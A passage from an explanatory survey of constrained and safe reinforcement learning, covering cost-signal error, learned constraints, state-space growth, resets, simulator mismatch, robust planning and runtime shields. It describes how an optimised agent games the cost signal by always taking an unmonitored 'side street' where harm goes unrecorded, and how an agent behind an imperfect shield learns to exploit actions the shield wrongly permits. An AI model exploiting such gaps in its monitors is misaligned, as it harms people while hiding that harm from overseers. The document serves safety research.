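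Errors that affect only some actions are more dangerous, because an optimised policy takes those actions more often. If the example also has a side street with reward 1 and harm 0.5, where the sensors record nothing, the best policy always takes it, so recorded harm is zero and true harm is 0.5. A check on earlier data might not reveal the problem, because if the agent had used the side street in 1% of episodes, the cost signal's average error would have been only 0.005.

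Uniform accuracy avoids this problem. If the signal understates the cost by at most e at every step, an episode of H steps exceeds the limit by at most eH. With 30 steps and e = 0.001, the designer can compensate by lowering the limit by 0.03. This again requires slack, so the designer can't do it when the limit is zero.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constrained learning only moves the problem of specifying the right behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that developers can learn costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture that learned constraints transfer better between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

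Safe RLHF offers evidence for the first claim, because its cost models were trained on human labels and harmful responses became much rarer over three rounds of training. But those models still misclassified some responses, so a learned constraint can reduce harm substantially without establishing that harm is rare. The Safety Gym results don't test the conjecture about transfer, because each agent stayed on the same task throughout, with the simulator's own costs.

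### Large state spaces, resets and change

Brantley and colleagues assume a finite list of states, and the number of episodes needed for their guarantee grows with the square of the number of states. A state in Wagner and colleagues' tasks can consist of up to 88 numbers. Dividing each of 88 numbers into just two ranges would give 2⁸⁸ states, about 3 × 10²⁶. Linear models avoid this growth only if the designer has features in which the environment is linear. For neural networks, duality theorems such as that of Paternain and colleagues show that good parameters exist, but they don't show that training finds them.

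The episodic theorems also assume that the agent returns to a starting state after every episode, whatever it has done. An agent that damages itself or injures someone cannot start again like this, which matters even when harm is rare. At one harm per million episodes, a fleet that runs a million episodes has only a 37% chance of causing no harm. The single-run objection to average visits also applies here.

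Some researchers therefore define safety as never entering a state from which the agent cannot return. Ray and colleagues reject this as a general definition because it also forbids good irreversible actions. They also note that standard algorithms that learn without a model or stored experience must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. A known safe policy allows the agent to explore cautiously, but the designer must already have one.

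An agent's mistakes during training are harmless in a simulator, and Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled environment. When an agent trains in a simulator, the guarantee depends on how closely the simulator matches the place where the agent will work. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a method from control engineering to reduce oscillation in the multiplier. It tests this method extensively in simulation and leaves tests on real robots to future work.

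Suppose the fast route's true harm is 0.8 instead of the simulator's 0.5. A policy that takes it 40% of the time then causes expected harm of 0.32. Under a robust formulation, the agent plans for the worst case in a range of possible harms. If the range extends to 0.8, the agent takes the fast route 25% of the time and keeps expected harm within 0.2, but its reward falls from 0.52 to 0.40. If the true harm is above the range, the guarantee fails again. Robust planning can also create a duality gap when the transition probabilities are uncertain, so Lagrangian methods may no longer find the best policy.

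A learner can instead keep adapting after deployment. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) covers rewards and constraints that change between episodes. But its bound on the multiplier divides by the Slater margin, so it does not apply to a limit of zero, which leaves no margin.

### Runtime shields

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any action it classifies as unsafe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking Lagrangian methods for such a hard safety filter, and says that physical systems often still need safeguards in training and in use. Wagner and colleagues also recommend pairing SB-TRPO with safeguards at deployment.

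Shields suit a requirement that harm never occur because they don't depend on average costs. A shield can apply the rule that Zuo and colleagues use for step-wise constraints and block every action that can cause harm or lead to a state without a safe action. This prevents all harm if the shield's model includes every transition that can occur. The model doesn't need the transitions' probabilities, and the shield doesn't need a Slater margin.

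Such a model is hard to obtain. Wagner and colleagues write that shields typically require accurate models of the environment and can take a lot of computation to run. According to Ray and colleagues, methods that correct individual actions can also be sensitive to how the designer represents those actions.

An imperfect shield can still help. If a policy would cause harm in 12% of episodes, as the safest method did on Point Goal, and a shield independently prevented 99% of these cases, harm would occur in 0.12% of episodes. That is a hundredfold reduction, but still 1,200 times a rate of one in a million. The assumption of independence may fail if the agent continues to learn behind the shield. If actions that the shield wrongly permits earn more reward, the agent will learn to use them, as with the unmonitored side street.
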